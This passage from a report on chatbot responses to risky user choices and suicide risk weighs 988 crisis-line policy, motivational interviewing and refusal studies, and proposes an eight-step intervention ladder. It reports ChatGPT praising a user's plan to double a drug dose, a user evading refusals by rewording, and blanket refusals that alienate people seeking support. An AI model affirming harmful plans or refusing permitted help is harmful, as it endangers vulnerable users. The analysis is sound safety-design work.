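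This makes it important who decides that an outcome is clearly better. Few people would object to a chatbot that steers smokers towards quitting. But if a chatbot evoked the doubts of the woman planning a religious fast until she gave up the idea, it would be practising hard paternalism, even if it did so gently. It should be neutral about whether she fasts and direct about the medical risks. With a suicidal user it shouldn't be neutral, and it can say openly that it wants the user to stay alive.

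The objection is also more serious for chatbots than for a single counsellor, because one company's choice of goals reaches millions of people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, found that participants readily followed a chatbot's advice but their wellbeing did not improve. People's willingness to follow a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it is steering them well. A partial safeguard is for the chatbot to state its goal, just as a smoking counsellor's job title makes the goal clear. The man with the antidepressant would probably not have minded hearing, "I'd like to help you avoid stopping all at once."

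### When the method is too slow or unsuitable

Motivational interviewing is for people who are ambivalent and have time to talk. It is not for the mountaineer who has weighed the risks and wants a weather forecast. Someone who has already decided to quit smoking needs a plan, and going back over her mixed feelings could make her doubt the decision. People who ask for facts, like the participant who wrote "You tell me", should usually get them.

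Asking permission has limits too. Sam Nelson told ChatGPT that he didn't want to hear about the dangers of what he had taken, and a counsellor who accepted that refusal would not have warned him about a possible overdose. Like a pharmacist, the chatbot still has to give the warning, but it can be brief and acknowledge that he didn't want to hear it.

Affirmations and reflections become dangerous when they reinforce sustain talk, a person's arguments for continuing a harmful behaviour. Trained counsellors learn not to affirm such talk, but ChatGPT did so when it praised Nelson's plan to double a dose. A model that has learned the warm tone of motivational interviewing without its focus on change may do this often. The method also suits drunk or severely confused people badly, and a simple request to wait until tomorrow or call a friend is better for them.

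In an emergency, drawing out someone's motivation wastes time. A person with symptoms of poisoning needs to be told immediately to call for help. So does a person who may be about to attempt suicide, even though a counsellor would want to explore that person's ambivalence later. At the Dutch helpline, before any counselling began, a worker checked whether each visitor was safe enough to talk. If a visitor could not be persuaded to keep away from lethal means, the worker referred them to the emergency services.

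## How crisis lines escalate when a caller may die

Like a chatbot, a crisis line counsellor must judge risk from a person's words alone. But when talking may not be enough, she can use active rescue, which means sending emergency services to a person at imminent risk without that person's agreement. The largest American crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022. It had received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats by March 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

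### The 988 Lifeline's policy

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires every centre to have written rules consistent with it. Counsellors ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. A companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages by text. If someone has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor asks about their desire to die, their intent, their capability and their "buffers", such as people or plans that give them a reason to live.

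Many callers have suicidal thoughts without being at imminent risk. Imminent risk requires a "close temporal connection" between the person's current state and actions that could lead to suicide. The counsellor must believe that, if nobody acts, the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill himself "in the very near future". A stated desire and intent to die, together with the capability to act on them, can be enough. For callers at imminent risk, the policy is effectively a graduated series of interventions.

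1. The counsellor engages the caller, building enough trust for him to help keep himself safe.
2. They agree on a safety plan, which might include asking a friend to stay the night.
3. If he needs more than that, they choose the least invasive help that can keep him safe. This could be a mobile crisis team (mental health workers who travel to the person) or an ambulance that he accepts.
4. The counsellor sends emergency services without his agreement, "only as a last resort", if he remains unwilling or unable to secure his own safety.

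When a suicide attempt is in progress, the counsellor still seeks the caller's cooperation but must request emergency help with or without his consent. The counsellor doesn't have to wait for gentler steps to fail, which Dawson worried ladders would require.

The counsellor who takes the call judges the risk, and a supervisor must be available for advice at all hours. Ideally, the supervisor approves any request for emergency services beforehand, though the policy doesn't strictly require it. A supervisor must review every request afterwards, preferably within 72 hours, and consider whether a less invasive approach could have worked. The review form covers whether staff looked for a psychiatric advance directive, a statement a person makes while well about how he wants to be treated in a crisis.

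Centres must also find out which local services could replace the police. If none exist, which was the problem in *Lake v. Cameron*, they must document their efforts to get public or private bodies to create some.

The Lifeline adopted its first policy on imminent risk because crisis lines had been doing too little. Brian Mishara and colleagues (2007) listened to calls at American crisis centres and identified 33 suicide attempts in progress. Staff sent emergency services to six of these callers, and eight others changed their minds. The researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger in the remaining 19 cases.

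A policy revision in December 2022 dropped the term "active rescue". Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

### How often counsellors send help

In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), Gould, Lake and colleagues studied how counsellors at 988's predecessor used these steps. Over nine months in 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each of 491 calls from people they considered at imminent risk. Callers collaborated on at least one step to keep themselves safe in 76.4 per cent of the calls. Some calls involved several steps, so the figures below overlap.

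| Step | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Caller agreed to act to reduce the risk, for instance through a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to a follow-up from the centre | 28.9% |
| Caller agreed to involve someone else for safety | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to a mobile crisis team | 4.5% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| Counsellor used a milder step without consent, such as contacting a third party | 3.7% |
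| Counsellor sent emergency services without consent | 24.6% |

In 39.1 per cent of calls, counsellors judged that the risk had fallen enough to make emergency services unnecessary. But when they acted without consent, they almost always went straight to emergency services and sent a mobile crisis team only five times. So the ladder had hardly any steps between persuasion and emergency services for callers who didn't cooperate, though it had many for those who did. Mobile teams have since become more common, and 34 states reported having them statewide in 2024, according to KFF.

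Volunteers took some action without the caller's consent in 43 per cent of their calls, and paid staff did so in 24 per cent of theirs. The difference remained after Gould and colleagues adjusted for differences between centres, although volunteers may have received harder calls. Counsellors acted without consent in 54 per cent of calls in which the caller engaged little with them, and in 18 per cent of other calls.

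The counsellors reported all of this themselves, using their own understanding of "imminent risk". The study shows which steps they chose, but not whether the callers survived or whether a gentler step would have been enough.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), by a researcher at Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs the 988 network, has the most detailed national figures for 988. It reports that one large group of centres sent emergency services in 2.0 per cent of nearly two million calls between October 2019 and September 2023. When callers were at imminent risk, 25.3 per cent of calls led to a dispatch with consent and 24.8 per cent to a dispatch without it. In another 8.4 per cent of these calls, responders couldn't find the person.

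The two per cent figure can understate how common active rescue is for the people most likely to face it. About one call in 120 led to a dispatch without consent. At that rate, the 15.8 million calls that 988 received between its launch and March 2026 would have led to roughly 130,000 such dispatches.

That estimate is rough. Only 20 centres in this group were still reporting by the end of the period, and Drapeau warns that centres counted imminent-risk calls and dispatches separately, so it is unclear how far they overlap. In a 2007 sample, one centre sent help in 0.5 per cent of calls and another in 8.5 per cent. CBS News reported that the federal agency overseeing 988 planned to have states count the contacts that lead to police being sent.

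### Lines that leave the decision to the caller

Trans Lifeline, an American peer support service run by trans people, doesn't use active rescue. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists three situations in which operators will call the authorities: when the caller asks them to, when there is a credible threat to someone else, and when the law requires them to report suspected child abuse. The organisation argues that a police visit can worsen the problems that made the caller suicidal, for example by exposing a young caller to a hostile family or leaving a poor one with a hospital bill.

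Samaritans, a British charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress, lists "People making their own decisions" among its values in *Our mission vision and values*. Its exceptions to this value resemble capacity law. Volunteers may tell someone else about a caller who is a child, or about an adult who can't decide about her own safety because she doesn't understand the risks, can't remember her situation or loses consciousness on the phone. They can do this only if they know who or where the caller is.

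Suppose a calm, sober adult says she has begun a suicide attempt. A 988 counsellor must request emergency help because her life is in danger. Under the Samaritans' exceptions, a volunteer would have to wait until she could no longer decide for herself, unless she accepted help sooner. Trans Lifeline would send help only if she asked. British services also differ from each other. Under CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy*, staff call emergency services without consent during an attempt if the caller has already given them enough information for responders to act.

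The Samaritans' approach respects the decisions of callers who are able to make them, but it requires volunteers to judge that ability over the telephone, which is hard even for psychiatrists at the bedside. And by the time a caller loses consciousness, it may be too late to save her. The 988 approach reduces both problems, but it overrides some callers who could have made their own decision.

### The case for active rescue

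The main argument for active rescue is that many suicidal crises pass. Richard Seiden (1978) traced 515 people who had been physically stopped from attempting suicide at one American site between 1937 and 1971. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after suicide attempts, and almost half said they had first thought about that attempt ten minutes or less before making it.

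Both studies support keeping people alive through a crisis, but neither tests sending emergency services to someone's home. The people Seiden traced may have been less determined than those nobody stopped. If a crisis can develop within ten minutes, an ambulance may arrive too late, which makes the counsellor's conversation with the caller more important.

Suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 were about 11 per cent lower than expected after 988 launched, according to a study that KFF cites. This is encouraging for the service as a whole, but it is weak evidence of the effect of active rescue, which follows only a small share of calls. No published study seems to have compared callers who received help without their consent with similar callers who did not.

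### The case against it

*911 Fails People in Mental Health Crises* (Herman and Gorenstein, 2026) reports that police often respond to emergency calls about mental health, and that these calls are the most likely to involve police use of force. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites data showing mental illness or a substance use disorder in 21 per cent of deaths involving police, and notes that at most 5 per cent of the population has a serious and persistent mental illness. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first figure covers a much wider range of conditions. Police responses still carry a real risk, and a counsellor who requests an ambulance may not control who arrives.

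A rescued person may then face involuntary detention. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied emergency psychiatric evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where chance largely determined which doctor a person saw. Among people whom some doctors would have detained and others would have released, detention nearly doubled the probability of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. This is strong evidence against treating detention as the safe choice when in doubt, though the result doesn't apply to the clearest emergencies, in which almost any doctor would detain the person.

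Fear of rescue can also discourage people from asking for help. Drapeau describes a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41 per cent worried that contacting 988 would bring the police and 40 per cent worried that they would have to go to hospital. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation.

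Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 trans people in 2015. About 70 per cent had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. The survey shows that a rescue policy affects people who never call, though it can't show how many died because they didn't call.

The disagreement is over how much harm an unnecessary rescue does. Suppose three out of every hundred callers who receive an active rescue would otherwise have died, and that rescue saves all three. Rescuing all hundred then does less harm than rescuing none if a death is more than about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary rescue. Most people would probably accept that if the other 97 only had an unwelcome visit from paramedics. The answer is less clear if some of them face violence or detention, or never ask for help again. A country can therefore change the answer by sending mental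 health workers instead of police.

The case for rescue is strong when an attempt is in progress, because the chance of death is high and there is little time for persuasion. It is much weaker when someone has suicidal thoughts but no intention of acting on them. A service that keeps active rescue should tell callers when it will use it, even though some will then say less.

### Safety plans, gatekeepers and warm handoffs

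A safety plan is a short document that the counsellor and caller write together. It records the caller's warning signs, things he can do to cope or distract himself, people and professionals he can contact, and ways to make his surroundings safer, usually by putting distance between him and anything he might use to kill himself. The caller keeps the plan for the next crisis, when thinking will be harder.

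Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients in emergency departments for American veterans. Over six months, 3 per cent of those who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3 per cent of those given usual care. The researchers compared different hospitals instead of assigning patients at random, and the follow-up calls may account for much of the benefit. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* adds that a plan doesn't suit every caller.

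Gatekeeper training prepares people without clinical qualifications, such as teachers, to notice someone at risk. In the best-known programme, QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), gatekeepers learn to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to someone who can provide it. In a randomised trial with staff at 32 American schools, Peter Wyman and colleagues (2008) found that QPR improved knowledge and confidence. But the staff who asked students about suicide more often after training were mainly those who already talked with students about their distress.

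A referral can fail even when the person agrees to it. In a warm handoff, the helper connects them directly to the next service, for instance by staying on the line until another counsellor answers. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) cites research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. It also points out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

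One suggestion is that chatbots could act as gatekeepers rather than as emergency services. This role is sensible because a chatbot can ask a direct question and help someone decide whom to call. However, a teacher can walk a student to the school counsellor's office, while a chatbot that shows a telephone number leaves the user to make the call, which is the hardest part.

### What a chatbot lacks

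Crisis counsellors are often not clinicians. In the study by Gould and colleagues, 15 per cent had a mental health licence, but nearly all had trained in suicide intervention or safety planning, and they averaged four years' experience. The 988 policy requires courses on assessing safety and using involuntary rescue, with extra training for text conversations. Developers can train a model on similar material, so the gap in training is probably the easiest to narrow.

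Supervision is harder for a chatbot to copy. A counsellor who can't decide whether to send an ambulance can ask a supervisor while the caller is still on the line, but a chatbot usually has to answer alone and within seconds. A company can review conversations afterwards, as crisis centres do, though that may not help the user whose conversation went wrong.

Saltz and Leibowicz also contrast chatbots with clinicians, who accept a duty of care and enforceable limits on when they may act without consent. An unlicensed crisis counsellor may not have all the same legal duties, but she works for a centre that must account for each request for emergency services. A chatbot company can write and change its own rules without asking anyone.

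Counsellors can also find out what happened next. About two-thirds of those in the 2012 study made safety-check calls within 48 hours. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2018) later interviewed 550 people who had received follow-up from crisis centres, and about 80 per cent said it had stopped them from killing themselves. People who valued the calls may have been more willing to give an interview, but even when a call changes nothing, the centre learns whether the person is still in danger.

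When 988 staff request emergency services, they must try to confirm that responders reached the person. A chatbot normally has to wait for the user to return, even if its company can alert a contact the user chose in advance. If the user stops replying after describing a suicide attempt, the chatbot may not have their location, and it can't detect whether they have found help, fallen asleep or lost consciousness.

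## The steps between compliance and refusal

When someone makes a dangerous choice, most of what nurses, counsellors and judges do falls between helping with it and refusing. Their practices have different purposes and sometimes contradict one another, but together they include nearly all the steps a chatbot's intervention ladder needs.

### Four human practices compared

| Practice | What triggers a higher step | Who decides | Role of consent | How the person comes back down |
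|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity law (England and Wales) | Evidence that an impairment probably leaves him unable to make this decision | Whoever is caring for him, or a judge if people disagree | Essential if he has capacity; if not, others act in his best interests | He regains the ability, or the next decision is one he can make |
| Drug harm reduction | Visible danger, such as failing breathing | The client decides about drugs, and staff decide about emergency aid | Essential unless he has collapsed | He recovers and can use the service again without promising to stop |
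| Motivational interviewing | Readiness to plan a change, or immediate danger | The client decides whether to change, and the counsellor decides whether to steer | The counsellor asks permission before giving information | The counsellor stops pressing and goes back to listening |
| Crisis lines (988) | Imminent risk, or an attempt in progress | The counsellor, ideally with a supervisor's approval | The counsellor seeks it at every step but can act without it as a last resort | The risk falls during the call, and they agree on a safety plan |

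All four practices begin by leaving the choice with the person, and all four let the person return to a lower level of intervention. A chatbot that treated someone as fragile for months because of one alarming message would break the second rule.

Consent given under pressure doesn't count for much. Under the 988 Lifeline's guidance, sending an ambulance is voluntary only if the caller asked for it or agreed to it "without coercion". By that standard, a user who agrees to call a friend because the chatbot threatens to stop talking hasn't really consented.

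The sharpest conflict concerns a capable adult who is about to die. English law let Ms C refuse dialysis because she could weigh the decision, but a 988 counsellor must send help to an equally clear-headed caller once an attempt is under way. Part of the difference is that the law doesn't treat refusing treatment as suicide, and the rest is that a judge applying the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* considers how someone is deciding, while the counsellor considers what will happen in the next hour.

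Harm reduction and motivational interviewing differ in their goals and in how they handle warnings. A needle exchange takes drug use as given, while a smoking counsellor wants the smoker to quit. The counsellor asks permission before giving information, but a drug checking service that found something lethal in a sample would be unlikely to ask first.

A chatbot can use both the judge's trigger and the crisis counsellor's if each leads to a different response. Doubt about how someone is deciding is a reason to slow down, explain and ask questions, and imminent danger of death is a reason to involve other people.

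### A ladder for a chatbot

The ladder below is this report's own synthesis. It draws on the four human practices, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The steps run roughly from least to most intrusive, and a chatbot can start at any step.

| Step | Example sentence | Justification it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer fully | "Here is the forecast for the ridge, hour by hour." | No sign that the answer adds serious danger | The chatbot misses a danger that the user didn't mention |
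| 2. Answer with specific risk information | "Some diabetes medicines make a long fast dangerous, so check yours first." | A serious risk that the user may not know about | Generic or repeated warnings that the user stops reading |
| 3. Ask about aims and circumstances | "What are you hoping the fast will do for you?" | The right answer depends on something only the user knows | An interrogation, or questions whose answers change nothing |
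| 4. Offer a safer version or partial help | "I can help you plan a shorter fast with medical checks." | The safer version still serves much of the user's aim | The user mistakes a partial answer for a complete one |
| 5. Withhold one dangerous detail and keep talking | "I'm leaving out the amount, but these symptoms need an ambulance." | The detail adds much more danger than benefit | The user finds the detail elsewhere, without the warnings |
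| 6. Plan for safety and refer | "Who could stay with you tonight while you wait for that call?" | Signs that the user may not stay safe alone | The user never contacts anyone |
| 7. Alert a person chosen in advance | "I'm letting your sister know that you may need her tonight." | A serious risk of death, and the user's earlier agreement to such alerts | The contact is asleep, unhelpful or part of the danger |
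| 8. Call for outside help without consent | "I'm asking for emergency help because I think your life is in danger." | An attempt in progress, or imminent risk that milder steps can't reduce | Police answer a false alarm, and the user never confides in anyone again |

Many chatbots can't take the last two steps. Step 7 requires a feature such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact, and step 8 requires knowing where the user is.

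Step 6 often fails because a referral is only a suggestion. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) summarises earlier research on this. Of the people who saw crisis line information while searching online about suicide, only a minority called. Programmes to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes to it but, on average, not their behaviour. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help, so the step works worst for them. After giving a telephone number, a chatbot should therefore ask whether the user will call, what might stop him and who could be with him when he does.

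An alert can fail in a similar way. 988 Lifeline recommends that counsellors find out whether someone who contacts 988 about another person is willing and able to help, for example by keeping watch until an appointment or going there with the person at risk. If an alert tells a user's sister only that he may be in crisis, she has to work out for herself what she can do.

Graded schemes for suicide risk already exist, but they cover only part of this ladder. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) includes a protocol, developed by clinicians, that gives a model different instructions for standard, elevated and crisis risk. Someone who feels hopeless or like a burden but shows no clear sign of imminent danger counts as elevated risk. A mountaineer planning a deadly climb would presumably count as standard risk, so the protocol doesn't help with his case. It also bars the model from telling users their risk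 level, which avoids labelling them but means they can't correct a mistaken rating.

### Refusal mixes two scales

When people say that a chatbot refused, they may mean that it withheld something or that it sent the user elsewhere. These belong on separate scales, one for how much content the chatbot withholds, from nothing to everything, and one for how far it intervenes in the user's life, from answering a question to sending someone to their home.

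The stock reply "I can't help with that, please call 988" withholds all the requested content and barely reaches into the user's life. A chatbot could also do the opposite, explaining the symptoms of poisoning in full while alerting the user's sister. On the ladder, steps 4 and 5 mainly withhold content, and steps 6 to 8 mainly extend the chatbot's reach. Step 3 extends that reach slightly by asking for private information, but withholds nothing.

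Some steps have no fixed order. Let *w(s)* be how much step *s* withholds and *r(s)* how far it reaches. Step *a* is clearly less restrictive than step *b* only if *w(a) ≤ w(b)* and *r(a) ≤ r(b)*, with at least one inequality strict. Suppose a chatbot could either refuse to write a fasting plan or write it and tell the user's sister. Refusing withholds more but telling the sister reaches further, and a woman who values her privacy would probably prefer the refusal. Dawson complained that the steps of the Nuffield ladder were badly ordered, and any single list for chatbots has the same problem.

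A high position on one scale also doesn't justify a high position on the other. A request for a dangerous detail is a reason to withhold the detail, but not to alert anybody. And alerting someone isn't a reason for the chatbot to stop talking to the user.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate five kinds of chatbot reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related help, partial compliance and full compliance. Participants liked full compliance best and partial compliance second. Partial compliance provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal, but the nine models in the study seldom used it.

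This supports the middle of the ladder, with two reservations. First, the participants were playing assigned roles, not seeking help, and they preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, so popularity is a poor guide to safety. Second, the partial replies were deliberately vague, with no sign that anything was missing. As with the pharmacy's list in *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy*, a user could take such a reply to be complete. On steps 4 and 5, a chatbot should say what it is leaving out, even if users like the reply less.

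### How refusals feel to people seeking support

The wording of a refusal is independent of both scales, and models often word refusals as judgments. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified what each reply did, what reason it gave and how it expressed the refusal. Seventy per cent of refusals gave an ethical reason, and only 6 per cent cited the model's own rules. Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic in the study, but about 40 per cent of them still presented the request as wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4 per cent.

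Li and colleagues used another model for most of the classifying and didn't test how users react. Still, a moral verdict seems unlikely to help someone who is already ashamed of wanting to hurt himself.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who had used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the professionals rated refusals 4.07 on average and the users 3.64. With so few people and such varied answers, that gap could easily be due to chance. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the study's scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, which are mostly complaints.

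One interviewee told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and started to wonder what would happen to his information. Another man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and said it was like losing a friend. He later decided it had been right, and added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. A disabled woman was wary of 988 because she feared a police visit and a loss of privacy, and she found suggestions to take a walk insensitive. A referral's usefulness depends largely on circumstances like these, which a chatbot has to ask about.

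The same woman preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject, because she could at least tell what was happening. She also liked that the companion app Replika would say it was still learning to discuss a topic. Users generally wanted a refusal to make clear that the limit was the system's and not their fault. But the chatbot shouldn't give a false excuse, so if a company has forbidden a topic, the chatbot should say that it has a rule.

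One of the professionals warned that giving only a crisis number can make people feel the AI is "hanging up on them". She suggested offering two services and asking which the user would be more likely to contact. She compared this to harm reduction because it gives the person a choice instead of an instruction.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) proposes a step-by-step procedure for refusing, called the Compassionate Completion Standard. It draws partly on a post by a user of the Chinese platform RedNote who had felt deeply understood by a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. Under the standard, a chatbot explains its limits before any crisis arises. When it detects a risk, it slows the conversation without ending it, acknowledges the user's feelings and says plainly that a rule limits what it can discuss. It then offers two to four safe options, such as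 a calming exercise or help with a message to a friend. After the user chooses, the chatbot takes responsibility for the limit, helps plan the next contact, checks that the plan suits the user and leaves a way back into the conversation. One suggested line is "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."

The standard mostly covers how a chatbot should phrase its response. It doesn't settle which details to withhold or when to alert someone, so it can improve steps 5 and 6 but can't replace the ladder. Nobody has tested it, and Ni and Yang call for trials to check whether the extra stages prolong dangerous conversations. The full procedure has ten stages, far too many for someone who has begun a suicide attempt. Another suggested line refers to "what's safe for both of us". This is misleading, because the chatbot is in no danger, and it could encourage a lonely user to feel responsible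 for a program.

Practitioners who work with children also object to blanket refusal. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of them, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, for *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*. Each read two or three invented messages from young people in trouble, with two real chatbot replies to each. Several thought a refusal could do harm, and one said it could teach a child who already feels alone never to ask for support again.

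The practitioners were just as critical of some replies that did help. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot supplied them without mentioning the age difference. Other replies rushed into advice, such as telling a hungry child to talk to a parent who might be struggling with addiction. Most of the practitioners wanted chatbots to ask about the situation first. They also noticed that a correct referral can put a child off. A girl who doesn't think of her relationship as abusive won't call a sexual assault helpline.

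The practitioners didn't always agree. When a chatbot told a child to speak to her mother, one thought the advice could be very dangerous and another approved of it. They were judging single replies to invented messages, so the study can't show what a real child would have done next. Even so, it gives a strong reason for caution about step 7 with minors, because the obvious person to alert is a parent, who is sometimes the person putting the child in danger.

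### Three requests

Suppose a healthy adult with years of experience wants help planning a solo winter climb on a route that has killed people. The chatbot should answer him and add the risks particular to that climb (step 2), such as getting caught in the dark if he doesn't turn back by a certain time. It could suggest that he leave his route and return time with a friend who will raise the alarm if he's late. This precaution would give him much of the protection of step 7 without the chatbot contacting anyone. The chatbot can skip step 3 because asking why he wants to climb wouldn't change the answer.

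Now suppose he mentions that he is 15. The information is no more dangerous than before, but the chatbot can no longer presume that he may take this risk for himself. It should ask whether an experienced adult is involved, decline to plan the solo ascent, and offer to help with a guided climb or a course (steps 3 and 4). It still has no reason to alert anyone. If it only suspects that he is young, it can explain what applies at different ages without asking his age, as one of the practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues suggested.

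The second request comes from the woman in the opening example, who wants a day-by-day plan for a very long religious fast. We set aside for now her remarks about a bad few months and wanting control. The chatbot should ask whether she takes any medicines and whether a doctor will check on her, because both affect the answer. It should explain which symptoms mean she must stop, and that returning to normal meals too quickly can also be dangerous. It can then help her plan a shorter fast, or a longer one under medical supervision (step 4). If she understands the danger and still doesn't want a doctor, the chatbot shouldn't keep pressing her. It can still decline to schedule the most dangerous days, since doing so doesn't prevent her from fasting.

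If the case includes her earlier remarks, a daily schedule might contribute to an eating disorder, although the remarks don't show that she is ill or unable to decide. The chatbot should ask what she meant by control and tell her that it is holding back the schedule until it understands (step 5). If she describes a fear of eating, it should suggest a doctor or an eating disorder service and help her work out what to say (step 6). If she describes a spiritual discipline that she has practised for years, it can return to step 4. Her distress is a reason to withhold more for a while, but not to tell anyone else about her.

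The third user writes that he intends to kill himself but gives no plan or time. The chatbot should keep talking with him and withhold anything that would help him do it. It should ask directly whether he has a plan and the means, and how soon he might act. A professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed described raising her level of concern with each such answer. If he isn't in immediate danger, he and the chatbot can make a safety plan and decide whom he will contact and how (step 6).

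In his next message, he says he has a plan for tonight and everything he needs. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) divides suicide risk into five stages and places the sharpest change in the response here, between thinking about suicide and planning it. The chatbot should now stop exploring his reasons. It should urge him to contact emergency services, ask him to move away from the means and get someone to join him, and alert his chosen contact, if he has one (step 7). Step 8 is justified if he has begun an attempt, or remains at imminent risk and refuses everything milder. Even then, the chatbot should keep trying to win his cooperation, as a 988 counsellor would.

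### Needless climbing

A system with eight steps may escalate too readily, especially if the company behind it fears lawsuits. The tools that detect suicidal content can make this worse. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested automatic moderation, which companies use to flag content that breaks their rules, on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels and tied each level to a response. Passive thoughts of death call for conversation, a safety plan and scheduled follow-up. Thinking about a method or having access to means calls for prompt evaluation. An attempt or immediate danger, the top level, calls for an emergency response. OpenAI's moderation tool put 21 of the 54 posts about passive thoughts in the top level, along with 69 of the 123 third-level posts. If those labels had determined the response, more than half of the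 people at the third level would have received an emergency response that the psychiatrist didn't think they needed.

The tool wasn't designed to grade risk, and the researchers had to choose the cut-off points themselves. Language models did better when their prompt contained the psychiatrist's definitions. On a measure that averages accuracy across the four levels, where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.56 and the best moderation set-up 0.40. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels, which favours the prompted models. Even with that advantage, a score of 0.56 is a poor basis for sending someone to a user's home. Every method did worst on passive thoughts, the level where it matters most to judge correctly whether talking is enough.

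A system can avoid escalating needlessly by requiring a specific fact for each higher step, such as the user's plan to attempt suicide that night, and by deciding in advance when to de-escalate. A conversation being about suicide isn't enough to justify a higher step. Reviewing decisions afterwards also helps, but 988's policy requires this only for calls in which staff requested emergency services. A company that copied the policy would also have to review conversations in which its chatbot did too little, or it would learn only to intervene less.

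Some critics would remove the top step, step 8. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all intervention without consent. A psychologist interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client may tell her nothing more, for fear that she will call the police again. She can often repair the relationship, but she doubted that an AI could. As long as users know that no one will come, a company could reasonably leave out step 8, since the other seven steps don't depend on it.

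### Learning which words to avoid

Sam Nelson got past some of ChatGPT's refusals by changing a few words. Any ladder that depends on what users say about themselves has this weakness, because the 15-year-old climber can say that he is 25. Publishing the ladder makes the weakness easier to exploit.

When a chatbot decides what content to provide by judging the information instead of the user, users gain little by rewording their requests, as with drug questions. If the information is in any guidebook, a lie about age does little extra harm. Details that are safe for one user and dangerous for another are harder to handle. For these, the more harm a lie could do, the less weight the chatbot should give to a claim it can't check. It should also remember the rest of the conversation. If someone says that he has taken a sedative and then asks a "hypothetical" question about it, the chatbot should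 answer with the knowledge that he has taken it.

The greater problem with alerts and emergency calls is that users who know that mentioning a plan may lead to one can keep the plan to themselves, and no rule about wording can prevent that. Keeping the triggers secret would work only until the first unexpected alert, after which the user would have good reason to feel tricked. Therapists also have to choose whether to disclose what would make them act, and one of those interviewed by Tang and colleagues tells every patient that she must act if she fears that they will kill themselves. A chatbot can reduce the temptation to stay silent by making step 6 useful enough to give people a reason to be honest before they reach step 7, though nobody has yet tested whether they would be.

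## How ChatGPT escalates, how other companies differ and what California requires

ChatGPT can now take nearly every step on an intervention ladder, up to alerting a person the user chose in advance. The model handles the conversation, and the product around it adds monitoring software, human reviewers and alerts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers the model but not the rest of the product.

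### From a first remark to an alert

Suppose a man in his thirties has named his sister as his contact in ChatGPT's settings. After asking for help with a spreadsheet, he writes that his family would be better off without him.

The system first has to detect the risk. He hasn't mentioned suicide, but feeling like a burden is one of the signs clinicians look for, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that indirect signs like this are harder to detect than explicit statements. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards sometimes failed to start because its software had rated a message as less serious than it was.

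More sensitive software would miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the software catches 90 per cent of those users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Only about one in eight flagged users would be a true case, which is accurate enough for offering a kind reply and a helpline number but not for contacting a relative.

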